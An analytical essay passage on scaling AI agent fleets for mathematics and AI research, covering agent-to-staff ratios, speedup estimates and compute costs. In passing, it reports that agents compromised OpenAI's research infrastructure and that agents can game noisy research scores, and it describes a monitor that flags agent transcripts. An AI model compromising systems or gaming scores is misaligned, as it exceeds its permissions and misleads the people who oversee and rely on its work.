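- In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The size of that effort is also unclear.

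### A thousand agents on a proof that already existed

Agents can divide the work much more easily when people have already supplied the main ideas. Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1995, and in September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete Lean version of a proof. A researcher and dozens of agents wrote it in 11 days with about six billion tokens. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project's state. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that links each statement to the smaller statements it was split into, so any agent could see which pieces were ready to work on.

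*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run with 1,000 agents, the top of the modest range. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through an ordinary database, without Prove2Me or a researcher directing them. They finished in 28.7 hours and used a third as many tokens as the first run.

The second run was nine times faster, but having more agents explains only part of this. Its agents also ran on a newer model and started with 47 lemmas (smaller results used in the main proof) that the first team had already proved. At the same rate per agent-hour, 300 agents would have finished in four days.

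Even a modest number of agents can overload a shared machine. When Anthropic ran 100 agents on one machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. For the run with 1,000 agents, it gave each agent its own small virtual machine.

### Whether a few strong agents are enough

The case for a small fleet is that a hard proof often depends on one or two ideas, followed by a long chain of reasoning that one agent can complete. Extra agents mainly provide extra attempts. Suppose that each agent has a probability p of finding the key idea on its own. The probability that at least one of n agents finds it is

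1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance for one agent | Chance for 300 agents | Chance for 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.3% | 10% |

If the model succeeds at least once in a hundred attempts, 300 agents are almost as likely to find a proof as 10,000. The larger fleet has a big advantage only when success is much rarer than that. Even then, the smaller fleet could catch up by making about 33 rounds of attempts, since 10,000 is about 33 times 300.

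A better model can make a much larger difference. If it raises one agent's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, at least one of 300 better agents succeeds 95% of the time, compared with 63% for 10,000 weaker ones. The table treats attempts as independent, so extra agents would help less than it shows if there is idea collapse, and could help more if they communicate well.

The 3-SAT and Euler results show that a few strong agents, or about a hundred, can be enough to solve a problem that experts had failed to solve. They don't show that a few would have been enough for Navier–Stokes. The physicist and science writer von Hippel (2026) writes in *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* that "one never quite knows how hard [mathematical ideas] are to find until they're found," so nobody can tell in advance whether a problem needs a few agents or many more.

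An institute with a few hundred agents could therefore start with a small team on each of several problems and add agents only where a team makes progress. OpenAI did much the same on a larger scale when it moved its agents to Navier–Stokes.

The models are harder to copy than the strategy. OpenAI's model was significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic used unreleased models for 3-SAT, the zeta function and the invariant subspace problem. The Jacobian counterexample is an exception because it was found with Fable 5, which outside companies such as Prime Intellect were also using by August. An institute limited to open-weight models, which anyone can download, would have weaker agents and might be several rows further down the table.

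### The attempts that nobody publishes

Laboratories rarely list the problems their models fail to solve, and the 14 million tokens for 3-SAT appear to cover only the successful search. If Anthropic made 100 attempts of that size for every success, the real price was about $70,000 instead of $700, which would still be cheap. Anthropic would have had to fail about 9,300 times for every success for 3-SAT to take as many tokens as Navier–Stokes.

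OpenAI's run is unusually informative because it includes some of the failures. The company attempted all six open Millennium problems, and its announcement reports solutions only to Navier–Stokes and the Euler problem. Work on everything other than Navier–Stokes used 170 billion tokens, more than half of the total. An institute that didn't know in advance which problem could be solved would have to run the whole search. At the linear rate, that would occupy 300 agents for about nine months, instead of four for Navier–Stokes alone.

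A challenge set in advance by an outsider is better evidence than a success that a laboratory picks afterwards. Von Hippel publicly challenged AI companies to do a very large calculation in theoretical physics, and Claude completed it within a month. Von Hippel chose the problem because physicists knew in principle how to do it but the computation seemed infeasible, so the result is better evidence that AI can carry out long calculations than that it can find new ideas. A single challenge can't show how often agents fail.

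### What carries over to AI research

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so the agents working on Navier–Stokes could follow up an idea as soon as they had it. They needed computing power for their own reasoning and for running code. An AI research agent that needs a two-hour training run to test each idea, and tests ideas one after another, can test at most 44 in 88 hours. Training runs also raise the price. Anthropic's April experiment cost $22 per agent-hour, about three times the estimate for Navier–Stokes. At that rate, 880,000 agent-hours of AI research would cost about $19 million, even with very small models.

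The difference in checking is just as large. Four days after Anthropic released its invariant subspace proof, Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) had rebuilt it and run it through three independent proof checkers on a PC. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, as the audit also did, but a statement is much shorter than a proof.

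With a check this reliable, a fleet can make a million bad attempts and still succeed with one good one. In AI research, even problems that can be graded have noisy scores that agents can game, so the highest of a million scores may well come from a run that was lucky or gamed the score. A larger fleet therefore raises the chance of a false success in AI research, but hardly raises it in mathematics.

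The mathematical results apply most directly to the parts of AI research that also have exact checks and need few experiments, such as designing a faster algorithm that must give the same answer as a slow one. 300 capable agents might achieve a great deal there. OpenAI's way of organising the search could also suit experimental work. An institute could run three groups of 100 on different approaches to an easier version of its problem, keep the groups separate for the first few days, and then share the best findings with all 300 agents.

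## How agents changed the pace of work inside OpenAI and Anthropic

The fleets that searched for proofs and biological leads worked for hours with little human direction. By contrast, a researcher at an AI company usually directs a few agents, reads their results and decides what to try next. OpenAI published two reports on this way of working, in September and November 2026, and Anthropic has released its own estimates. Neither company has timed the same research project with and without agents, so their figures don't measure how much agents speed up research. But the figures come from everyday AI research, including tasks that no benchmark covers, and they help identify what still slows it down.

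### A few agents for each person

By mid-August, OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. That comes to 24.8 agent-hours, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, or about one agent running around the clock for each person. Before June, the agents' total runtime was shorter than human working time. The count includes subagents, which other agents start. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure.

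At this ratio, an organisation of about 290 people would run 300 agents nonstop. An institute of thirty people with 300 agents would have ten per person, or 240 agent-hours per person per day. OpenAI says that in June the top 1% of daily users across the company regularly ran a little over 60 agent-hours a day. Its experience therefore can't show whether each person could keep ten agents usefully busy.

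In August, the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers. By October, the median was $2,400 a day, according to OpenAI's November report. A fourfold rise in about two months fits the growth rate Emberson describes in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Anthropic paid human researchers $150 an hour in its follow-up study, and at that rate $2,400 would buy two days of a person's work. For an outside institute paying list prices, this much inference would be worth the money only if each researcher's agents contributed as much as two extra people.

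The average is higher than the median because some people spend far more than the rest. In August, the top 10% each spent over $7,000 a day and the next 40% at least $600, so the average was at least $940. By November, the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day, as Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Spending also rises when researchers switch to a more expensive model or let agents reason for longer, so four times the spending doesn't mean four times as many agents.

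### Tasks that agents finish alone

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that the agents' unaided success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, counting only tasks that researchers delegated. Researchers presumably avoid delegating tasks they expect an agent to fail, which raises the rate. But OpenAI found that researchers delegate harder work as agents improve, which lowers it. In the September report, an AI classifier judged whether agents had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

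Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. A simple calculation shows how much human time these rates could save. Suppose a task takes a person T hours, instructing an agent and checking its work takes c hours, and the person has to do the whole task whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the person spends on average

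c + (1 − p) × T

hours per task. The table assumes that every task would take a person three hours and that instructing and checking takes 15 minutes.

| Work | Agent succeeds | Human time per task | Saving in human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, March | 23% | 2.6 hours | 1.2 times faster |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks, October | 46% | 1.9 hours | 1.6 times faster |
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 0.9 hours | 3.4 times faster |
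| Writing inference code | 25% | 2.5 hours | 1.2 times faster |

A project split equally between monitoring runs and writing inference code would see its human time fall by a factor of 1.8, and the code would take up three quarters of the time that remained. Calendar time could fall by less, because an agent that watches a training run frees a person for other work but doesn't make the run shorter.

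An institute with spare copies of a model could give each coding task to five of them. If their failures were independent, at least one would succeed 76% of the time, compared with 25% for a single copy. But copies of one model tend to fail at the same things, and somebody would have to recognise the correct attempt.

Over the six months to July, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that were four to eight hours long. OpenAI nevertheless says it has reached its goal of an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition even if people often have to correct it.

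*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the November data to estimate how long a task can be for agents to finish it 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the leading models on September 1. Naam finds that this is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's real work, which is therefore about 12 minutes. The figure for Google is about nine minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the tasks researchers delegate may be impossible for anyone, which would make the agents look worse than they are. Still, the gap suggests that it is risky to leave a fleet of agents unsupervised because of good benchmark results.

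### 124 times the tokens

OpenAI's researchers are also running more experiments. In August, the number per active experimenter was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. OpenAI notes that the rise coincided with greater use of Codex, but that its available compute also grew significantly.

Naam compares this rise with the growth in agent use, reporting that OpenAI's token use per researcher grew 124-fold while the number of experiments per researcher grew only 1.6-fold. The comparison comes from an earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), which argues that AI's self-improvement is too weak to sustain itself.

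The text of OpenAI's September report gives neither number, so Naam presumably read them from its charts. The first is plausible, since usage that doubles every month grows 128-fold between January and August. The second is harder to check because OpenAI describes experiments per *active experimenter*, not per researcher. If agents allowed more people to run experiments, the number per researcher would have risen faster than the number per experimenter.

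If both numbers are right, the elasticity of experiments with respect to tokens is

ln 1.6 / ln 124 ≈ 0.10

which means that doubling the tokens went with about 7% more experiments. This would be dismal as a parallel returns exponent. Three hundred agents would make progress only 1.3 times as fast as thirty equally able people.

But tokens are a poor measure of the research workforce. People did nearly all the work at the start of the year, so a 124-fold rise in the agents' tokens did not mean a 124-fold rise in total labour. If an hour of an agent's time is worth an hour of a person's, and the agents' runtime grew in line with their tokens, then the agents' contribution per human workday rose from 0.025 workdays to 3.1. Total labour rose only fourfold, from about 1.0 workdays to 4.1. The same 1.6-fold rise in experiments then gives an elasticity of 0.34, more than three times the token-based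 estimate, though the value of an agent's hour is a guess.

The number of experiments is also a poor measure of progress. Agents spent many of their tokens on code, troubleshooting and monitoring, which can improve an experiment without adding to the count. The count also doesn't reflect how well chosen an experiment is or how many chips it uses. Researchers who gain both agents and chips might run larger experiments instead of more of them.

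Changes in compute could also bias the estimate in either direction. If OpenAI's chips had increased 1.6-fold and its experiments had stayed the same size, the added chips alone could explain the whole rise. Estimating the returns to agents would require varying the number of agents while keeping the model, staff and chips the same, but OpenAI changed all of these at once.

### When OpenAI restricted its strongest models

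After discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down part of its training system on July 20, 2026, and then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for deployment. The amount of compute used for this kind of training fell sharply while teams adapted.

On August 7, OpenAI added restrictions on only its Astra models, after early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the reinforcement-learning workloads that OpenAI analysed, the number of GPUs allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2% in the following week. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline.

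These percentages also reveal how large the two groups were. If A is Astra's allocation before the restrictions and B is everything else, then

0.172 × B = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so B was about 2.9 times A. Astra-class models had about a quarter of the GPUs, and the total fell by only about 2%.

OpenAI's researchers found other uses for most of the freed GPUs within a week, which suggests that they had experiments waiting for computing power. If a shortage of ideas or labour had been holding the company back, many of those GPUs should have stood idle. With experiments already waiting, adding agents would mainly lengthen the queue, unless the agents picked better experiments or reduced the computing power each one needed.

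The evidence is limited because teams may fill any GPUs they can get, and the replacement experiments may have been much less valuable than the originals. Agents may also have made the switch easier by rewriting code for other models. Still, the two episodes suggest that a large laboratory can quickly work around the loss of one type of model but has much more trouble when it loses a shared training system. A small institute probably depends on a single cluster, so an outage there would stop the experiments of all 300 agents.

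### Decisions that people still make

Agents now do some of the work that researchers used to wait for colleagues to do. Several teams at OpenAI held office hours to help colleagues whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. A busy internal help channel also became quieter. A researcher who gets an answer at once instead of waiting for a colleague can finish sooner, even without writing more code.

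Choosing what to work on has changed much less. OpenAI states that people still decide which ideas and results to pursue. Planning also makes up a minimal share of the agents' output, but this is weak evidence, since the decision to abandon a project takes far fewer words than the code for it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent, similarly found that people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject, so an institute's best researchers may be able to use the most agents.

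To test whether Claude can make better research decisions than its staff, Anthropic took real research sessions and stopped them just before a researcher took a wrong turn. According to BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected*, Mythos Preview chose a better next step than the researcher 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The improvement is real, but the test covers only moments when the researcher was about to make a mistake, and leaves out the many moments when the researcher was right and Claude might have gone wrong. Anthropic cautions that Claude has not yet shown the judgement to choose which problems matter most.

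Human attention also limits how many agents one person can direct. If each task takes 15 minutes to assign and check, a person with ten agents needs two and a half hours to attend to them all. Each agent must then work for at least that long between visits, and the person has no time for anything else. OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks of that length when they worked without help.

People can delegate much of the checking too. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent transcripts a week for closer inspection, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a person. This makes a large amount of agent work manageable, but the system catches dangerous behaviour, not poor research. Nobody has a way to detect poor research with as little effort.

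### How much of the work Claude leads

Anthropic estimated that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that the company will publish such measures regularly. Anthropic uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI takes no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level prompt while people only supervise. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but none of the work reached AL5.

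To make the estimate, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, messages and documents, and sorted them into 378 categories. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model graded how automated it was. This method covers far more of the company's work than counting code does. Its weakness is that Claude both gathers the evidence and grades its own role.

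The rise from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more abrupt than it was, because work counts as led by Claude only once it reaches a threshold between two levels. If many kinds of task were just below that threshold in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all past it by August.

Converting Claude's share of the work into a speedup also requires assumptions about staff time. If the 26% used to take up 26% of staff time and now takes none, and everything else goes at its old pace, staff would work 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). If Claude also doubled their speed on another 64% of the work, where it collaborates, they would work 2.4 times as fast. The second figure is close to what Kwa estimated from the growth in Anthropic's code, but it depends on the assumed doubling, which nobody has measured.

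### What staff think they gain

Anthropic's own staff report larger gains. Kwa notes that the median respondent in a March 2026 survey estimated a fourfold increase in output. The website tokenfeed reports that the survey covered 130 employees and that Anthropic believes the true gain is somewhat lower. An Anthropic system card that the LessWrong user wunan discusses gave a median gain of twofold among heavy users and a mean of more than threefold. The mean is higher because some people reported very large gains. Wunan suspects the numbers are inflated.

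The suspicion is reasonable. In an earlier METR trial, software developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to inexperience with the tools, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. METR (2026) nevertheless concluded in a May review that an Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

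Even an honest and well-calibrated answer can exaggerate the gain. If an agent takes one hour to build a dashboard that would have taken a person 20, its user may report working 20 times faster. But without the agent, nobody would have spent 20 hours on a dashboard. Kwa sees this at METR, where colleagues have had agents diagram all the dependencies in a project, or redo its entire statistical method for one sanity check. Such work has some value, but it is far less useful than the hours a person would have needed for it suggest.

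### Progress across a whole company

Both companies make more cautious claims about overall progress than about individual productivity. In its September report, OpenAI says agents are "meaningfully accelerating" research but doesn't say by how much. Its November report includes a capability index, OpenAI ECI, that combines many test scores into one number. The index is a better guide to progress than the amount of code, but it also rises when a company buys more chips or hires more people, so on its own it can't show how much agents contributed.

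In April, Anthropic wrote that AI's contribution was "well short of" a sustained doubling of the company's progress, with gains concentrated in engineering, not research judgement. In its August risk report, Anthropic said AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Staff could still be producing two or three times as much, because under Greenblatt's rule labour would have to speed up 3.5-fold to double overall progress on the same chips.

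The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks on it, held about fifteen interviews, and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

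METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models rests largely on Anthropic's own capability index. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

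METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. Outsiders can't check this reasoning properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

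If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, AI alone makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, just under the doubling Anthropic says it has not reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Under Greenblatt's rule, progress 1.8 times as fast on the same chips requires labour to be about 2.9 times as productive. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 means labour could be 1.5 to 5.7 times as productive.

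METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that fully automated AI research could be less than a year away. Naam objects that Anthropic has published much less detail than OpenAI, whose agents still need a lot of help with ordinary tasks. Both companies' results can be right, because agents that fail at half of their longer tasks can still save a researcher a lot of time on the other half.

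Neither company needed ten agents per person to achieve these gains in speed. At OpenAI's August ratio of agents to staff, an institute of thirty people would run about 30 agents around the clock. If OpenAI's agent runtime grew in line with its spending between August and October, the October ratio would give the institute about 120. With equally good models and Anthropic's estimated gain in labour, the institute's staff might make progress about 1.8 times as fast on the chips they already have, with most of a group of 300 agents unused.

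## What three hundred copies of an open-weight model would cost and could do

Whether those unused agents matter depends on their cost. An institute with thirty researchers that ran 300 copies of a model around the clock for a year would use 2.63 million agent-hours. At $22 per agent-hour, the rate in Anthropic's April experiment, that would cost about $58 million, enough to pay roughly 190 researchers $300,000 each.

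Those researchers would work about 385,000 hours, so an hour of a researcher's time costs as much as 6.8 agent-hours. On price alone, the agents are the better purchase if one of them achieves more in an hour than a person does in about nine minutes. The comparison slightly favors the researchers, because the $22 per agent-hour includes the agents' training runs, while the researchers' price excludes the chips they would need.

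### Why $22 is a small-model price

The agents in that experiment trained a student model with only 4 billion parameters. If their thinking cost about $4 an hour, as it did in Anthropic's follow-up, experiments accounted for the other $18, about 80% of the total. The share was similar in most of METR's runs, at 70 to 90%.

If the agents ran the same experiments on Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, each experiment would need 26 times as much computation. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses about 104 billion of them for each token (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*), and training computation grows roughly in proportion to the parameters in use. The $18 would become $468, and 300 agents would cost $1.24 billion a year.

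Training a large model from scratch costs even more, because it also needs more text. If the text grows in proportion to the parameters in use, an experiment costs 676 times as much (26 squared). A single price per agent-hour is therefore not much use for planning, because the cost of running the agents depends on the model they use and the cost of their experiments depends on the model they study.

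### The chips that 300 copies need

All the copies on a server share one set of weights, so the institute doesn't need a separate server for each one. At four bits per parameter, K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 1.4 TB. A server with eight Nvidia B300 chips has 2.3 TB of memory, which leaves about 0.9 TB for the text the copies are working on. 中华网's *GPUStack Day 0 支持 Kimi-K3* (2026) describes a test of the previous version, Kimi K3, on one such server.

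Memory speed gives a rough estimate of how fast each copy runs. Eight B300s can read about 64 TB a second, enough to read all the weights about 45 times a second. Each pass produces at least one token for every copy, so 40 tokens a second per copy is a reasonable assumption. Much higher speeds are possible, probably with fewer copies on each server. 杨 (2026), in *vLLM 深度优化 Kimi K3 推理*, reports 224 tokens a second per user on eight of the closely related GB300 chips, and 403 on sixteen with better software.

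The number of copies that can share a server is harder to estimate. In the test that 中华网 describes, ten simultaneous requests took 100 seconds with 64,000 tokens of input each and 225 seconds with 200,000, using the faster of two serving programs each time. Long records of earlier work therefore reduce capacity a lot. But the test used random text, which prevents some of the usual shortcuts from working, while real agents mostly reread what they have already read. In a benchmark of agent workloads in *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026), servers could reuse more than 95% of the input from storage.

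I assume thirty copies per server and a rental price of $4 per chip-hour. The price is a guess, and doubling it would double every cost in the table.

| Copies per server | Chips for 300 copies | Cost per year | Researchers for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | $8.4 million | 28 |
| 30 | 80 | $2.8 million | 9 |
| 60 | 40 | $1.4 million | 5 |

Moonshot's prices suggest that the first row is a sensible upper estimate. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a post on a Korean programming forum, lists them as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At 40 tokens a second, a copy writes 144,000 tokens an hour, which cost $1.44. Suppose it also makes sixty requests an hour with 100,000 tokens of input each, and reused input costs a tenth of the normal price. Input then adds $1.74 an hour, and 300 copies cost $8.4 million a year.

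A faster version of the model costs twice as much per token and runs two to three times as fast, according to Kimi's launch post. It would be worth the money when a copy spends most of its time generating tokens, but would save very little time when it is waiting for a two-day training run.

The institute could also use a cheaper model. 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026) calculates that K3.1 Pro costs 16 times as much as DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash at off-peak prices. Software can reduce the cost of serving Flash further. doubleAI's *GB300 speed on B200 hardware* (2026) reports three times the peak throughput of vLLM, a widely used serving program. The saving would not be worthwhile if the weaker model couldn't do the research. In several of the earlier experiments, the choice of model mattered more than the number of agents.

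New hardware will soon make these estimates out of date. According to vLLM (2026), Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips serve agents with 7.8 times the throughput per chip of the GB200, an earlier generation. Their peak arithmetic speed at four-bit precision is only five times as high, so the cost of running the agents may fall faster than the cost of their experiments.

### Two ways to divide 400 chips

Suppose the institute has 400 chips, which cost $14 million a year to rent. It could run 300 copies on 80 of them and leave 320 for experiments, or run 75 copies on 20 and leave 380. The table assumes that each copy can design and analyse one experiment an hour.

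| | 300 copies | 75 copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for thinking | 80 | 20 |
| Chips for experiments | 320 | 380 |
| Experiments an hour, at 1 chip-hour each | 300 | 75 |
| Experiments an hour, at 16 chip-hours each | 20 | 24 |

If each experiment takes one chip for an hour, the fleet of 75 copies leaves 305 chips idle, and the institute should run more copies. If each experiment takes eight chips for two hours, the fleet of 300 can start only 20 an hour, and each copy waits 15 hours for its turn. The fleet of 75 runs more experiments in that case. The fleet of 300 runs short of chips once experiments need more than about 1.1 chip-hours each, and the fleet of 75 does once they need more than about 5.

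A count of experiments doesn't measure their quality. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's rule to describe the same trade-off. Research needs labour to come up with experiments worth running and compute to find out which ideas work. But under the rule, extra labour can make up for missing chips, for example by choosing better experiments. With a parallel returns exponent of 0.5, the rule predicts that the larger fleet makes about 35% more progress, whatever an experiment costs. The advantage disappears only if the exponent falls to about 0.1.

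The exponent could well be that low on a single problem. When Gao and colleagues limited experiment compute on autoresearch, nine agents did no better than two. I would trust the rule more for an institute with many problems, where extra copies can work on separate ones.

### Three jobs for the fleet

The next table shows how much the size of an experiment matters. The figures are for 320 chips, assuming each performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, roughly 40% of its peak speed at sixteen-bit precision.

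| Job | One experiment | Chip-hours | Experiments per copy, with 300 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's training recipe | 10¹⁹ operations | 2.8 | 9 a day |
| Post-training a small model | 30 minutes on one chip | 0.5 | 51 a day |
| New large model | 1% of the training run for Kimi K2.5 | 16,000 | One every 21 months |

#### Improving a small model's training recipe

The public record gives some idea of how fast people have improved small models. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using public recipes and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025. At 10¹⁹ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The whole public field therefore improved training efficiency by 51% a year through data and 24% a year through recipes.

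The NanoGPT speedrun fixes the data, so it leaves out data work, which is the more productive half of this job. Data work also seems easier to divide among agents, because each can filter a different collection of text. But the results are noisy, so Patel and Han had to repeat training runs to get clearer comparisons, and a fleet of agents would have to do the same.

I expect the fleet would beat the thirty researchers at first on a recipe that nobody has worked on much. An agent running on Kimi K3 closed about half of the gap to the human record in Prime Intellect's August test, and K3.1 Pro is a better model. People would do better at the frontier, where the easy improvements are gone. The best agent in METR's study improved the record by 1.5%. Nine researchers cost as much as the fleet's thinking and should pass that within a day or two.

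The best arrangement is for people to work with a few dozen copies. The copies can collect the known improvements and test people's ideas, and the institute can move them to another problem when their progress levels off.

#### Improving post-training against a good test

Post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from a large body of text, can raise a model's ability a great deal. Moonshot made K3.1 Pro from K3 without repeating the initial training. The score on a broad index of abilities rose from about 44 to 55, 虎嗅网 reports. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss after initial training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

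The fleet would do best on this job, provided the models are small. Experiments like those in Anthropic's follow-up took about half an hour on one GPU. If each of the 300 copies ran one experiment an hour, they would use 150 of the 320 chips, so the institute could run more copies. Teams of five beat human researchers' untested proposals in the follow-up, so the institute could also split the 300 copies into 60 teams of that size and give each a different failure to fix.

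People would still have to write the tests. Anthropic suggests that evaluating ideas, rather than coming up with them, could become the main bottleneck in alignment research. It also recommends letting agents test their methods on several kinds of data. Checking every method on four datasets instead of one takes four times as much compute for that part of an experiment, but this is probably the best use of the idle chips. Thirty people writing and checking tests while the copies search for methods would do better than either group alone.

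The advantage shrinks as the models being trained grow. Anthropic's longer runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters used eight GPUs per agent, and at that ratio 320 chips support 40 agents. Training all of K3.1 Pro's parameters with standard methods takes about 45 TB of memory (16 bytes per parameter), which requires 156 chips. The institute could do only two such runs at a time, so nearly all the copies would be waiting. It could use much less memory by training only a small set of added parameters, but then it could not test every kind of method.

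#### Developing a new large model

Epoch AI estimates how many operations it took to train several models. The table converts two of these estimates, and the limit that Anthropic says most of its 2026 models stayed under, into time and money. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 320 chips | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 7 months | $6 million |
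| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 years | $73 million |
| Limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 10 years | $111 million |

The institute could just about train a model on the scale of K2.5, which came out in January 2026, if it ran no other experiments for seven months. Without the copies, it could use all 400 chips and finish in five and a half months. Running the copies would therefore slow the project down unless they found an improvement that saved at least a fifth of the training.

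The obvious plan, to develop the recipe on small models and do one large run at the end, risks missing methods that work well only in large models. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A fleet that tested it only at the smaller scale could easily drop it. Davidson thinks this has little effect on forecasts for AI companies, because they probably measure progress every few months, but the institute could run a test at K2.5's scale only once in seven months.

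With 400 chips, it makes much more sense for the institute to download K3.1 Pro and use the chips for post-training than to develop a new large model, whether 300 copies or thirty people do the work. If the institute had to develop a new model, people with a few copies to write code and watch the run would do better than all 300 copies.

### How far behind an open-weight model is

The institute's copies would be weaker than those in a leading laboratory, though estimates of the gap vary. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares overall test scores. When Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the model matched a score that a public closed model had first reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by December 3, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. *The State of Open Source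 AI* (Mozilla, 2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can finish, which means that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long.

Mozilla also finds that this task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. I doubt they will, because the gap tends to widen again with each new closed model.

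Public tests may also overstate open models' abilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5's 66.4%. But on ProgramBench, where agents rebuild whole programs, it scored 31.5% against 65.0% for a commercial model. Research is more like ProgramBench, because a fleet has to keep a large body of work consistent for days.

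These comparisons use models that the public can buy, but a laboratory's own researchers have better ones. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. The institute's copies therefore lag Anthropic's internal models by more than 93 days, though outsiders can't measure how much more.

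### What Anthropic's account means for a small institute

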